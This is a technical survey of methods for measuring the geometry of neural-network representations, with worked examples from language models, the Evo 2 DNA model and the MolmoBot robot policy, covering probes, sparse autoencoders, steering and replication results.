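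The curvature of a curve is the angle its direction turns divided by the distance covered. Each corner of the correct hexagon turns by 60°, or 1.05 radians, over a side of length 1, giving a curvature of 1.05, close to the circle's true value of 1. The on-manifold distance is the sum of the steps along the curve. Opposite corners are 3.00 apart along the hexagon, 3.14 along the circle and 2.00 in a straight line. The ratio of on-manifold to straight-line distance shows how badly a straight path would misrepresent the factor. Noise lengthens every step, and dividing the factor into narrower bins adds more steps, so a path through raw centroids can get longer even if the curve hasn't changed. Fitting a smooth curve first, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for the mountain car, is therefore safer.

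### Measures that need no alignment

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between points and ignores their positions. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of centroids and correlates these distances with the ones a theory predicts. This works even when the theory gives no coordinates, only distances such as the number of steps between two categories in a tree of animals. It can also compare two networks whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. It is weaker at finding faults, however. In the six-point example, the correlation across the 15 pairs is 0.89 despite the misplaced value.

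Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move while staying on the shape. If a point has twice as many neighbours within twice the radius, the data lie on a curve, and if it has four times as many, they lie on a surface. A curve that winds through ten dimensions therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one, although PCA would need ten components to hold it. The estimate needs many closely spaced points, so it's useless for twelve months. At very small radii it measures the noise, which spreads in every direction. (A related count, effective dimension, has been more useful for predicting failures.)

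Persistent homology detects loops and holes. The researcher joins every pair of points closer than some distance, fills in any triangle whose three corners are all joined, and then gradually increases the distance. A loop that survives over a wide range of distances is probably a feature of the shape. In the correct hexagon, a loop appears at a distance of 1.00 and fills in at 1.73, whereas with the misplaced point it does not appear until 1.55. Persistent homology can distinguish a circle from an open arc however much either one bends, but it ignores labels, so it would not detect that the twelve months were in the wrong order around a ring.

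### Shapes that come from the method

A centroid can lie where no activation does. If "May" the month and "may" the verb form two clusters, their average falls in the gap between them. Averaging can also shrink a shape. If the ring of months is rotated 45° clockwise in one kind of sentence and 45° anticlockwise in another, the averaged ring has 0.71 of the true radius. If the two rings were half a turn apart, the average would collapse to a point. Researchers should therefore plot the individual activations and measure the shape separately in each context before pooling them.

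PCA has its own artefact, in which a single gradient often appears as an arch. Suppose five positions along a road each activate two adjacent entries of a list, so that neighbours share one entry. Neighbours are then 1.41 apart and all other pairs are exactly 2 apart. The first position is as far from the third as from the fifth, which is impossible for points in order along a straight line. The bend is therefore real, as it was in the arch of historical years, but it is a mistake to interpret the second axis as a second factor, such as how extreme a value is. Random walks in many dimensions produce similar arches, although their only structure is that successive steps are close together.

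A flexible map can even find a circle in data that have none. Suppose each month is represented by an unrelated vector with thousands of entries. The twelve vectors are then all about equally far from one another. If the distances are exactly equal, projecting the vectors onto a suitable plane gives month j the coordinates cos(30°·j) and sin(30°·j), up to scale, which form a perfect ring in calendar order. Projecting them onto another plane gives a perfect ring in alphabetical order.

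A researcher can tell a ring fitted to unrelated points from a real one by the share of the spread that its plane holds. For unrelated points, the plane covers 2 of the 11 dimensions and holds 18 per cent of the spread, whereas the calculation for real months predicted 43 per cent. A held-out test also distinguishes them, because if the researcher fits the map to eleven unrelated points, the twelfth lands near the middle of the ring.

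The usual control is to shuffle the labels, as Shai and colleagues did with their belief states. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of plane, perhaps a thousand times, and checks how often the result fits as well as it does with the real order. For a continuous factor, this test is too easy to pass, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that almost any gradual change in the input would cause. Random walks of the same length and step size are a harder comparison.

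An untrained network is another baseline. Pictures of a car at neighbouring positions share most of their pixels, so an encoder with random weights will also place them close together and may trace a smooth curve. A curve like this in a trained network is evidence of learning only to the extent that training improved it. Sparse autoencoders need the same check, because common aggregate scores often fail to distinguish features that reflect learned computation from those a random network would also produce.

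In the robot-policy study, researchers also checked whether straight paths of the arm stayed straight within the three-dimensional subspace. They compared the paths' curvature there with their curvature in a random three-dimensional projection, since a short path may look fairly straight in almost any projection.

Another of their controls measures how closely two probes can be expected to agree. They fitted one probe for short distances to the target and another for long ones, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.04, close to a right angle. But two copies of the same probe, fitted to different halves of the data, had a cosine of only about 0.23. The difference between 0.04 and 0.23 is real, but much smaller than the difference between 0.04 and 1. The researchers also generated artificial activations with a single direction for distance, and there the two probes had a cosine of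 0.95. So the procedure doesn't always produce right angles, though probes seem to be much easier to fit on the artificial data than on the real network.

### A known factor with an unknown shape

Fitting a probe for x, y and z finds only the directions that carry x, y and z. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a method, the Manifold Probe, that does not fix the target in advance. It searches for any smooth function f of the factor z that a linear readout of the activation x can predict, by minimising

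Σ (f(z) − wᵀx − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the readout's weights small, and the third penalises sharp bends in f, which would otherwise twist to fit noise. The function f must have mean zero and variance one, or the method would return f = 0 and predict it perfectly. Once it has found the best function, it looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with those before it. A regression then finds the direction u in which each function moves the activation, and the estimated manifold is

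φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, another Meta language model, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, fitting it on half and testing it on the rest. The function it predicted best was almost the year itself, which a standard probe would also have found. The probe could also predict other functions of the year. When Modell combined the best five into functions that were each close to zero over most of the range, these separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test half.

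To check whether the model uses this curve, Modell asked it for the release years of 1,400 works and added a multiple of φ(z) for a target year to its activations at one layer. This raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20. The steered model was about as likely as the unsteered one to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Success varied a lot with the target year. Modell compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so we do not know whether the curve steers better than a single straight direction would.

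The method also assumes that the factor is independent of everything else in the activation. This is hard to satisfy for release dates, because the mix of genres changes over the decades, and any such change would become part of the estimated curve. The method also needs a lot of data. Modell suggests tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, or running PCA first to shorten the activation vectors.

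### Factors that nobody has labelled

If researchers do not know which factors to look for, they need a method that works without labels. A sparse autoencoder is one option, but it treats each of its directions, called features, as a separate concept, so how it handles a curve is not obvious. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways, which a circle of weekdays can illustrate:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features covers the plane of the circle and the same group is active for every day.
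- In shattering, each feature covers one stretch, such as Thursday, and few are active together.
- In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap along the circle, and no small group accounts for all of it.

Researchers first trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, helices and Möbius strips. Compact capture, where a small group of features represents a whole shape, worked best when the autoencoder could use about four features per activation, and got worse with fewer or more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found dilution, where a shape is spread across many more features than it has dimensions. They measured this by picking features one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, becoming active every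 ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

A researcher who examines one feature at a time will therefore miss the curve. Bhalla and colleagues try to recover it by grouping features, and they argue that the obvious method, grouping features that point in similar directions, is unreliable, because features for neighbouring stretches of a curve may point in quite different directions. They look instead at which features are active together. They record each feature i as sᵢ = 1 if active and −1 if not, and fit a formula borrowed from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

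p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The numbers h account for how often each feature is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features after accounting for the other features. The links are mostly positive in compact capture and strongly negative in shattering, where the feature for Monday is inactive when the activation represents Thursday. A strong link of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same shape.

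To compare the methods, Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links separated the three groups cleanly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Similarity of direction did not separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had already used labels to select the nine features. On the full set, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and also found a shape that seems to represent uncertainty about scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the statistics.

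In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) change the autoencoder itself. Their block-sparse featurizers learn groups of directions, called blocks, and describe each activation with a few blocks. The coordinates within an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The length of the coordinate vector measures how strongly the block's factor is present, and the vector's direction gives the factor's value. The block's axes are arbitrary, so the researchers run PCA inside each block before plotting it.

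They too began with artificial mixtures of known shapes, and measured how much of each shape's variance a single unit recovered. The blocks scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where the best possible score was 0.99, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53. The comparison favours blocks, because the artificial data fit the assumption built into them, and one unit of an ordinary autoencoder is a single direction, which cannot reproduce a circle.

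Their second comparison is fairer. It counts the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy, including the bits that identify the active units. Suppose 8 of 1,000 blocks are active, and each block has 4 directions. Identifying those blocks takes about 64 bits, whereas identifying any 32 of 4,000 separate directions takes about 265. But blocks can also require extra bits, because every coordinate in an active block has to be sent. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four directions, and longer with single directions. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three.

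Fel and colleagues also reanalysed InceptionV1, an older image model with neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. One block covered all orientations in a single closed loop, while individual neurons and ordinary features each covered only part of it. Waves completing one, two and three cycles per full turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the loop's variance. Enough waves can reproduce any shape, so they also compared the result with a random baseline and found that it was far from that baseline.

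A shape that emerges without labels still needs a controlled sweep to confirm what it represents. For a DINOv3 block that seemed to represent brightness, the researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun, and the block's strength followed the true brightness. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests whether training from different random starting points yields the same blocks and how well the blocks resist spurious correlations. It also proposes blocks of varying sizes.

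### Whether single neurons are enough

These methods all assume that the useful units are directions, or groups of directions, that researchers have to find. But a neuron is a single entry in one of the network's internal lists, which anyone can read without training anything. Researchers largely gave up on individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*, argues that they gave up too soon.

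Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces and flames. His team audited the language model Qwen3-32B, and he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The newsletter thezvi, which reproduces long extracts from his essay, warns against comparing this with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that his earlier project could interpret in 2023, a figure that came from a much older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning.

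IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the Othello probes, finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete account of any neuron, because a neuron could play a different role in combination with others. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and the technical paper has not yet appeared.

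Independent work supports part of his case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, so neurons are a reasonable place to start looking for unknown factors. The geometry is still useful, because a neuron can have one clear meaning and show only part of a shape. Each curve detector in InceptionV1 is easy to describe, but a researcher has to look at the whole loop to see whether the orientations are evenly spaced or whether one is out of place.

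## A genome model and a robot policy examined factor by factor

Biologists have worked out a family tree of bacteria, and a simulator records exactly where a robot's hand is. Researchers can therefore check the geometry of representations in DNA models and robot policies against known answers, which they cannot do for most networks.

### Bacteria in a DNA model

Evo 2 is a network that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. Arc Institute and its collaborators, including Goodfire, trained it on genomes from every domain of life (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026). Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) compares the model's activations with the evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The distance between two species on this tree is the total length of the branches connecting them, which is proportional to the number of mutations separating them in 120 marker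 genes.

Closely related species have nearly identical versions of many genes, and nearly identical inputs produce similar activations whatever a network has learned. The researchers therefore avoided comparing the same genes across species. For each species, they chose random stretches of 4,000 letters, covering about 5 per cent of the genome, and recorded the activations at layer 24 of 32. They averaged over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, so that the model always had some context, and then over all the stretches to get one point per species.

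They estimated on-manifold distance with the nearest-neighbour method that Modell and colleagues had used for dates, linking each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that connected all the species. These distances rose roughly linearly with evolutionary distance (correlation 0.78).

The linear relationship fails at the largest evolutionary distances. Nearly all of these pairs include a member of the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls, very small genomes and ambiguous stop codons (the three-letter signals that end a protein). Goodfire suggests that the nearest-neighbour links may represent this order badly, which is plausible because a few links out of an isolated group determine its distance to everything else. But the tree is based on mutations in 120 genes, whereas the activations come from random parts of the genome, which may change at a different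 speed. The model could be representing these unusual genomes accurately, in which case the tree is a poor standard for them.

The researchers also trained a linear map to reduce each species to ten numbers so that the angle between two species matched their evolutionary distance. The correlation between angle and distance was 0.98, and the ten dimensions accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance.

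The 0.98 correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a linear map from 4,096 numbers could send about 2,400 species to almost any positions. When the researchers left whole branches of the tree out of the fitting, about 20 at a time, the correlation was about 0.9. The map worked as well for species left out at random as for those in the training set, but a random species usually has close relatives in the training set.

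*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to repeat the work, found the same pattern, but much weaker. The attempt took 4.5 days and used one graphics processor and 2,458 species.

| Compared with evolutionary distance | Goodfire | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between activations (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| On-manifold distance | 0.78 | 0.379 |
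| Angle in the ten-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The replicators took their species from three files of a larger dataset, and this sample may cover the tree unevenly. Goodfire reports the 0.98 for its training species, so it is comparable with the replicators' 0.504, although they suggest it came from held-out branches. A linear map could probably have fitted the replicators' training species much better than 0.504, so some of the gap may come from how they trained it. But the gap is also wide in the on-manifold comparison, which involves no such training.

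It is also unclear how much of the tree Evo 2 has inferred. Goodfire found that a separate predictor could recover the ten coordinates, with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often each combination of up to four letters appears in the genome. Related species use similar combinations, so a network that only summarised these frequencies, which help it predict the next letter, would place relatives close together. Measuring what Evo 2 adds would require knowing how well the frequencies alone reproduce the tree. The replicators also mention that one of Evo 2's training datasets has each organism's classification written into the DNA every 131,000 letters, so the model may have learned part of the tree from labels.

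### What the robot policy receives

MolmoBot, a robot policy from the Allen Institute for AI, follows instructions such as "Pick up the mug". According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), its developers started from a model already trained on real images and text, and the robot demonstrations they added all came from scripted planners in simulation. On real robots it succeeded in 79.2 per cent of pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2 per cent for π0.5, a strong policy trained on real demonstrations.

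The network has two parts with 36 layers each. The vision-language part receives the instruction and images from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. For each camera, it gets the current frame and one from eight steps (about half a second) earlier. The other part, the action expert, receives the arm's joint angles and reads from the vision-language part at every layer. It outputs 16 steps of movement, and the robot carries out eight of them before the network runs again. The vision-language part never receives the joint angles, so it has to infer the arm's position from the images.

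*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses the simulator to control the factors directly. In 945 scenes, it combines five placements of an object with ten arm poses, so that the positions of the hand and the object vary almost independently. It always tests its probes on houses left out of the fitting.

### Position and distance

Both positions occupy three-dimensional subspaces of the vision-language part, but the network represents the hand more precisely than the target. Tables differ in height from scene to scene, so a probe can score well on height just by identifying the scene. After the researchers subtracted each scene's average, R² was 0.92 for the hand and 0.57 for the target.

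The position of the hand is readable from the first layer. The target's position becomes readable at the words of the instruction only between layers 12 and 21, presumably because the network first has to identify which object the instruction refers to. Other visible objects are detectable only in the activations for their own image patches. The network seems to keep the coordinates of the object it needs rather than those of every object on the table.

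The action expert represents the hand's position accurately to 1.1 cm, but the subspace it uses is a stretched copy of the space around the robot. The researchers moved the hand and predicted the change in activation from the change in position. The median error was 4 per cent of the change in activation with an unrestricted linear map, and 29 per cent with a map limited to rotation and uniform scaling. The stretch would register as a mismatch under Procrustes alignment, but it does little harm because a later layer can undo it with a single matrix multiplication.

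The researchers found two nearly perpendicular directions for the distance from the hand to the target, although a single number would be expected to lie along one line. They call these directions a centimetre ruler and a metre ruler. To find the metre ruler, they fitted a probe to the distance after replacing every value below 15 cm with 15 cm. For the centimetre ruler, they replaced every value above 15 cm with 15 cm. An object 40 cm away should therefore read 40 on the metre ruler and 15 on the centimetre ruler, and one 6 cm away should read 15 and 6. As the hand approaches the target, the activation moves along one arm of an L and then along the other.

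They also removed directions from the activations one at a time and refitted the probes. Removing the directions for near or far distances damaged only the readings for that range. The near ruler's error was about 1.5 cm whether or not anything was touching the object, so it was not simply detecting contact. It was not a copy of the hand's position either. These checks rule out a single straight direction for distance, but a line that bends gradually could also give different near and far probes, so the two rulers may be a convenient description of one bent line.

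Either way, the departure from a straight line makes sense for the task, because an error of 2 cm hardly matters when the hand is half a metre away but can ruin a grasp close up. The network represents the last few centimetres on a separate scale, and within this range the logarithm of distance fits the activations better than distance itself.

A single probe recovers the direction to the target at all ranges, with a median error of 11.7°, compared with 33.1° for always guessing the average direction.

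### Contact and the stages of a task

A probe on the vision-language part predicts whether the gripper is touching the object with 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for always giving the more common answer. But in an ordinary grasp, contact begins at about the same time as the gripper closes, so the probe could be detecting the gripper's closure or the time since the start instead of contact.

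To separate these, the researchers stopped the arm and moved the object in 1 cm steps, either into the open gripper before a grasp or out of the gripper during a grasp. The same probe, fitted only on ordinary episodes, still detected contact well above chance. Detection did not get worse when they forced the gripper closed during the early touches. The network therefore represents contact in a way that does not depend on the usual order of events.

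The result for task phase is less robust. The researchers divided pick-and-place episodes into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing, using the simulator's records of the gripper and the object. A classifier on the action expert's activations identified the phase with a balanced accuracy of 92 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This suggests that the network keeps track of where it is in the task.

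To test this, they simulated a pause. At chosen moments they ran the policy once with its normal two frames and once with the current frame repeated, so that nothing appeared to have moved for half a second. They then compared the gripper commands for the next eight steps.

| Phase when the arm appeared to stop | Change in share of steps commanding a closed gripper |
|---|---|
| Reaching | up 43 percentage points |
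| Transporting | unchanged |
| Placing | down 68 percentage points |

During reaching, the network's representation also shifted towards "grasp". In an actual pause, this could make the robot close its gripper before it reached the object. During placing, the representation usually still indicated "place", but the gripper tended to open. The researchers ran the placing test at the last moment before the normal release, so the pause mainly made the gripper open earlier. The harm would depend on how far the object still was from the surface.

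The researchers attribute this to the training demonstrations, in which the arm stops when the gripper opens or closes. The policy receives no record of its past actions, so it has to infer the phase from the images each time, and a stationary arm is normally a good sign that the gripper should act. The representation therefore matches the training data but uses motion as a substitute for progress through the task. The classifier could still score 92 per cent because pauses in the middle of a reach are rare in ordinary episodes. Retraining on demonstrations that include such pauses would test this hypothesis directly.

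*VREgo* (2026), a study of robot policies that learn from human demonstrations, describes the opposite symptom. Human demonstrators typically waited about a second after setting an object down before opening the hand. The policy received only the current observation, so it could not tell how much of that second had passed. In 144 of 155 predictions made with the gripper closed, the policy placed the release at the 48th of 50 steps. Each new prediction postponed the release again, so the robot often never let go.

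There is little evidence that a longer memory would solve the problem. MolmoBot's developers trained a version with a third frame from about a second earlier, and its average success rate in simulation was 62.4 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the two-frame version. Those tests covered ordinary tasks and did not measure behaviour after a pause. All three frames would also be identical after a pause of more than a second.

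### A wrist that cannot complete a turn

The last joint of the arm rotates the gripper. In *Robot and interface specifications*, the manufacturer, Franka, gives the joint's limit as 3.0159 radians (172.8°), and the policy study puts the same limit on both directions. The joint therefore covers 345.6° and cannot cross the remaining 14.4°.

The researchers set this joint to 39 angles across its range, kept the other joints still, and recorded the action expert's activations. The activations formed an open arc whose ends were far apart. If they had lain on a circle of radius 1, the two ends would have been 0.25 apart, compared with 2 for opposite points.

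Whether the open arc is an error depends on which factor the network is supposed to represent. The ends should nearly meet if that factor is the gripper's orientation in the room, because the gripper looks almost the same at both. They should be far apart if it is the state of the joint, because the arm has to rotate through 345.6° to get from one to the other. The open arc is more accurate for moving the arm, since a controller that treated the ends as neighbours could try to take the short way round and push the joint against its stop.

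The arc, however, seems to come largely from the way the developers encoded the joint angle, so it is not evidence that the network discovered the joint limit. The action expert receives the angle as an ordinary number, which is −172.8 at one end and 172.8 at the other. Any smooth function of that number could trace an open curve, even in an untrained network. The researchers also rotated the simulated joint through full turns, far beyond its physical range. After one turn the images were identical to those at the start, but the action expert's activation was 28.8 units away and did not return. The vision-language part, which receives only images and text, returned exactly to its starting point. If the developers had supplied the angle's sine and cosine instead, the two ends of the range would have been close together in the input.

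The vision-language part represents the wrist only weakly. Its R² for orientation peaks at 0.31, compared with 0.87 in the action expert. If the policy mishandled two nearly identical grasps on opposite sides of the joint limit, a lack of visual information about the wrist would be at least as plausible a cause as the arc.

### Editing a belief and editing an action

The effect of editing a robot policy's activations depends on whether they represent the state of the world (a belief edit, in the study's terms) or a command (an action edit). A belief edit is like warming a thermostat's sensor, which turns the heating off and makes the room colder, while an action edit is like operating the boiler switch, which controls the heating directly.

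The wrist behaves like the sensor. As on the helix, no single vector works along the whole arc. The researchers trained a small network to map the activations onto an exact circle and back, so they could rotate a point on the circle by a chosen angle and add the resulting change to the activation. When they applied an edit once, the policy commanded a rotation of about 0.33° in the opposite direction for each degree of the edit. They call this the compensation effect. The policy appears to turn the wrist back as if it had turned too far.

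Repeating the edit each time the network ran, over 32 steps, made the wrist rotate against it by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle. This only roughly fits the explanation that the policy is simply correcting a false reading of the wrist. If the policy corrected a third of the apparent error in each of four rounds, 0.67⁴, or 20 per cent, of the error would remain. The wrist would then have turned by 0.8 times the written angle, and it could never pass 1.0. If each edit instead turned the wrist by the same third of the written angle, the total would be 1.3. The measurements are closer to this constant turn, although they come from only six scenes. The direction of the effect is clear, but the explanation is less certain.

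For the gripper, the researchers used a technique called pullback. They searched for a vector that, when added to the action expert's activation, would flip the gripper command while holding the arm still. They did this for 1,666 combinations of a moment and a desired command. At layer 32, the vectors for closing pointed from the cluster of open-gripper activations towards the closed-gripper cluster, and the vectors for opening pointed the other way. The search used only the output, so this agreement with the natural activations is good evidence that the axis matters to the policy. A single direction accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation among the vectors.

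Editing only that direction flipped the gripper but also moved the arm joints more than the full 768-number edit did. The researchers call this leakage, and adding more directions removed the excess. The remaining 30 per cent of the variation is not all noise, because some of it cancels the unwanted arm movement. The researchers measured these effects on the predicted commands and did not run the edited commands on the arm.

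The gripper results also show that probes can read a variable in layers where edits no longer control it. Probes could still read the gripper command in the later layers of the vision-language part, but by layer 28, edits flipped the command no more often than a control edit did.

### The same shapes on real robots

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on recordings of real robots from a public collection called DROID, comparing MolmoBot with π0.5 and MolmoAct2, another policy from the Allen Institute. They could not teleport objects in recordings or know exactly where everything was, so they examined only the gripper, the wrist, the hand's position and the distance to the target. They measured that distance from the hand to the place where it later began to close.

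The hand's position was linearly readable in all three models, with R² between 0.78 and 0.92. The two rulers for distance also appeared in all three, though less sharply in MolmoBot, which had never trained on data from real robots. In the other two models, a single direction flipped the gripper in 94 to 96 per cent of attempts, but it moved the arm 2.4 to 4.3 times as much as the full edit did, so the leakage recurs. The main direction accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in π0.5 and only 31 per cent in MolmoAct2.

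The wrist was the least consistent factor, with R² between 0.52 and 0.69, and the real data are not enough to determine whether its shape is an open arc or part of a circle. In the recording for this test, an operator turned the joint from −79° to 84°, and a 163° section of a perfect circle is also an open, nearly semicircular arc. To distinguish the two, the sweep would have to come close to both joint limits.

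The researchers used Procrustes alignment to compare shapes across models, and all the similarities were well above those for shuffled data. But they first projected each model's activations onto probes for the same labels. Two models whose probes both recover x, y and z will produce similar clouds of points, however differently they arrange everything else. The researchers acknowledge that this projection accounts for part of the agreement. The two rulers and the gripper leakage are better evidence of shared structure, because neither follows simply from fitting the same labels.

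## Testing whether the model uses the shape

A shape in the activations can match the structure of the inputs and still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer produces three numbers, the first two place the month on a perfect ring, and the next layer multiplies both of them by zero. We would find the ring by measuring the activations, but deleting it would not change the network's output. Real networks are rarely this simple, but a later layer may use a second copy of the month instead of the ring, or the ring may be a by-product of word statistics, as it is in word embeddings.

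To test whether a network uses a shape, researchers steer the network by moving an activation along that shape. The output should change to match the activation's new position if later layers depend on the shape, and won't change if they don't.

### Two curves for the days of the week

Wurgaft and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They wrote 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last word of the prompt in layer 28 of 32.

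They grouped the activations by correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" are both in the Wednesday group. They then reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes through each group's centroid. They closed the curve into a loop for weekdays and months and left it open for letters and ages.

They fitted another curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q is the Hellinger distance:

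d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The Hellinger distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Suppose the model gives the correct day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. The output for Monday is then 0.66 from the output for Tuesday, 0.95 from Wednesday's and 1.00 from Thursday's. These distances place the days in a loop, but only because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days. If it always gave the correct day a probability of 1, the outputs for any two days would be exactly 1 apart, and they would have no order to compare with the activations.

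### What "approximate isometry" means

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the two curves as approximately isometric, meaning that distances along one are roughly proportional to distances along the other. They measure this by correlating the two sets of distances along the curves, and compare the result with the correlation they get using straight-line distances between activations.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
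|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Both curves pass through the same values in the same order, so on both the distance from 20 to 60 is the sum of 40 steps, and irregularities in individual steps mostly average out. If the step lengths varied at random by 30 per cent, independently on each curve, the correlation for 91 ages would still be about 0.99. The high correlation for ages therefore mainly shows that neither curve has a few enormous gaps. The correlation for months, which have fewer values to average over, is only 0.89.

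### Moving along the curve

Intervening on the activations is a stronger test. For each pair of values, such as Monday and Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, along either the fitted curve or a straight line. At each step, they ran the rest of the model for 16 prompts and averaged the outputs.

Along the curve, the model's answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle some of it went to words that are not days.

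They measured the distance from each output to the nearest point on the output curve, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), and summed the distances over the 50 steps. The total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line for weekdays, 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. On average, the total was 2.8 times as large along the straight line.

For weekdays, a total of 0.93 over 50 steps is about 0.019 per step, or a 98 per cent overlap with a natural output. Most of the straight line is therefore harmless, and the damage is probably concentrated near the middle. For ages, the overlap is about 76 per cent on the straight line and 90 per cent on the curve, so even the curve produces noticeably unusual outputs.

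The score also cannot detect skipping. An output that jumped from Monday to Thursday would always be close to some point on the output curve, so it would score almost perfectly. The evidence for skipping comes from the plotted probabilities.

The curve succeeds partly because it passes through each day's centroid, and inserting the average activation for Tuesday should make the model answer "Tuesday". A curve through the same seven centroids in alphabetical order would probably produce answers in alphabetical order. Only the stretches between centroids test the ring, because there the model should divide its probability between neighbouring days. Comparing the calendar curve with a scrambled one would be a fairer test of the shape than comparing it with a straight line.

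Steering along the curve changed only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, while linear steering overwrote all 4,096 numbers in the activation. Some of the garbling under linear steering may therefore come from losing information about the prompt.

### Choosing a route without labels

Wurgaft and colleagues describe each method as finding the shortest path under a different definition of length. Linear steering uses ordinary length. Steering along the curve corresponds to a rule that makes a step more expensive where natural activations are rare:

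cost of a small step = its length / √(α × density + β)

where α and β are positive constants. The shortest path then bends to stay among activations that the model really produces. A third rule sets the cost of a step by how much it changes the output.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) built a version of the output-based rule. They trained a small network to convert each activation into a short list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists matched the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. They then searched for the path that was shortest after this conversion. They didn't have to label the prompts or decide in advance whether the values formed a loop or a line, but they did have to list the relevant answer words.

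On the same four tasks, the paths learned by Oozeer and colleagues scored 12 times better than the baselines for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse for letters and ages. If this holds up, following the activation curve is not always the best way to get natural outputs. But the learned paths replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while both baselines changed only 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference explains part of their method's advantage in driving the model to the target answer. The weekday result also comes from only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings.

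### Running the test backwards

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from the outputs, in a test they call pullback. They chose a path along the output curve, such as from Thursday to Sunday, and marked 20 target distributions on it. They then searched for activations that would make the model produce those distributions in order. The search did not use the fitted activation curve. It began with the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted ten control points to reduce the mismatch between the model's outputs and the targets.

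Many different activations can produce the same eight probabilities, so the search could have found a path unrelated to the activation curve. The researchers used an R² to measure how close the path came to the curve. A value of 1 means that the path lies exactly on the curve, and lower values mean larger distances from the curve relative to the path's own spread.

| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
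|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

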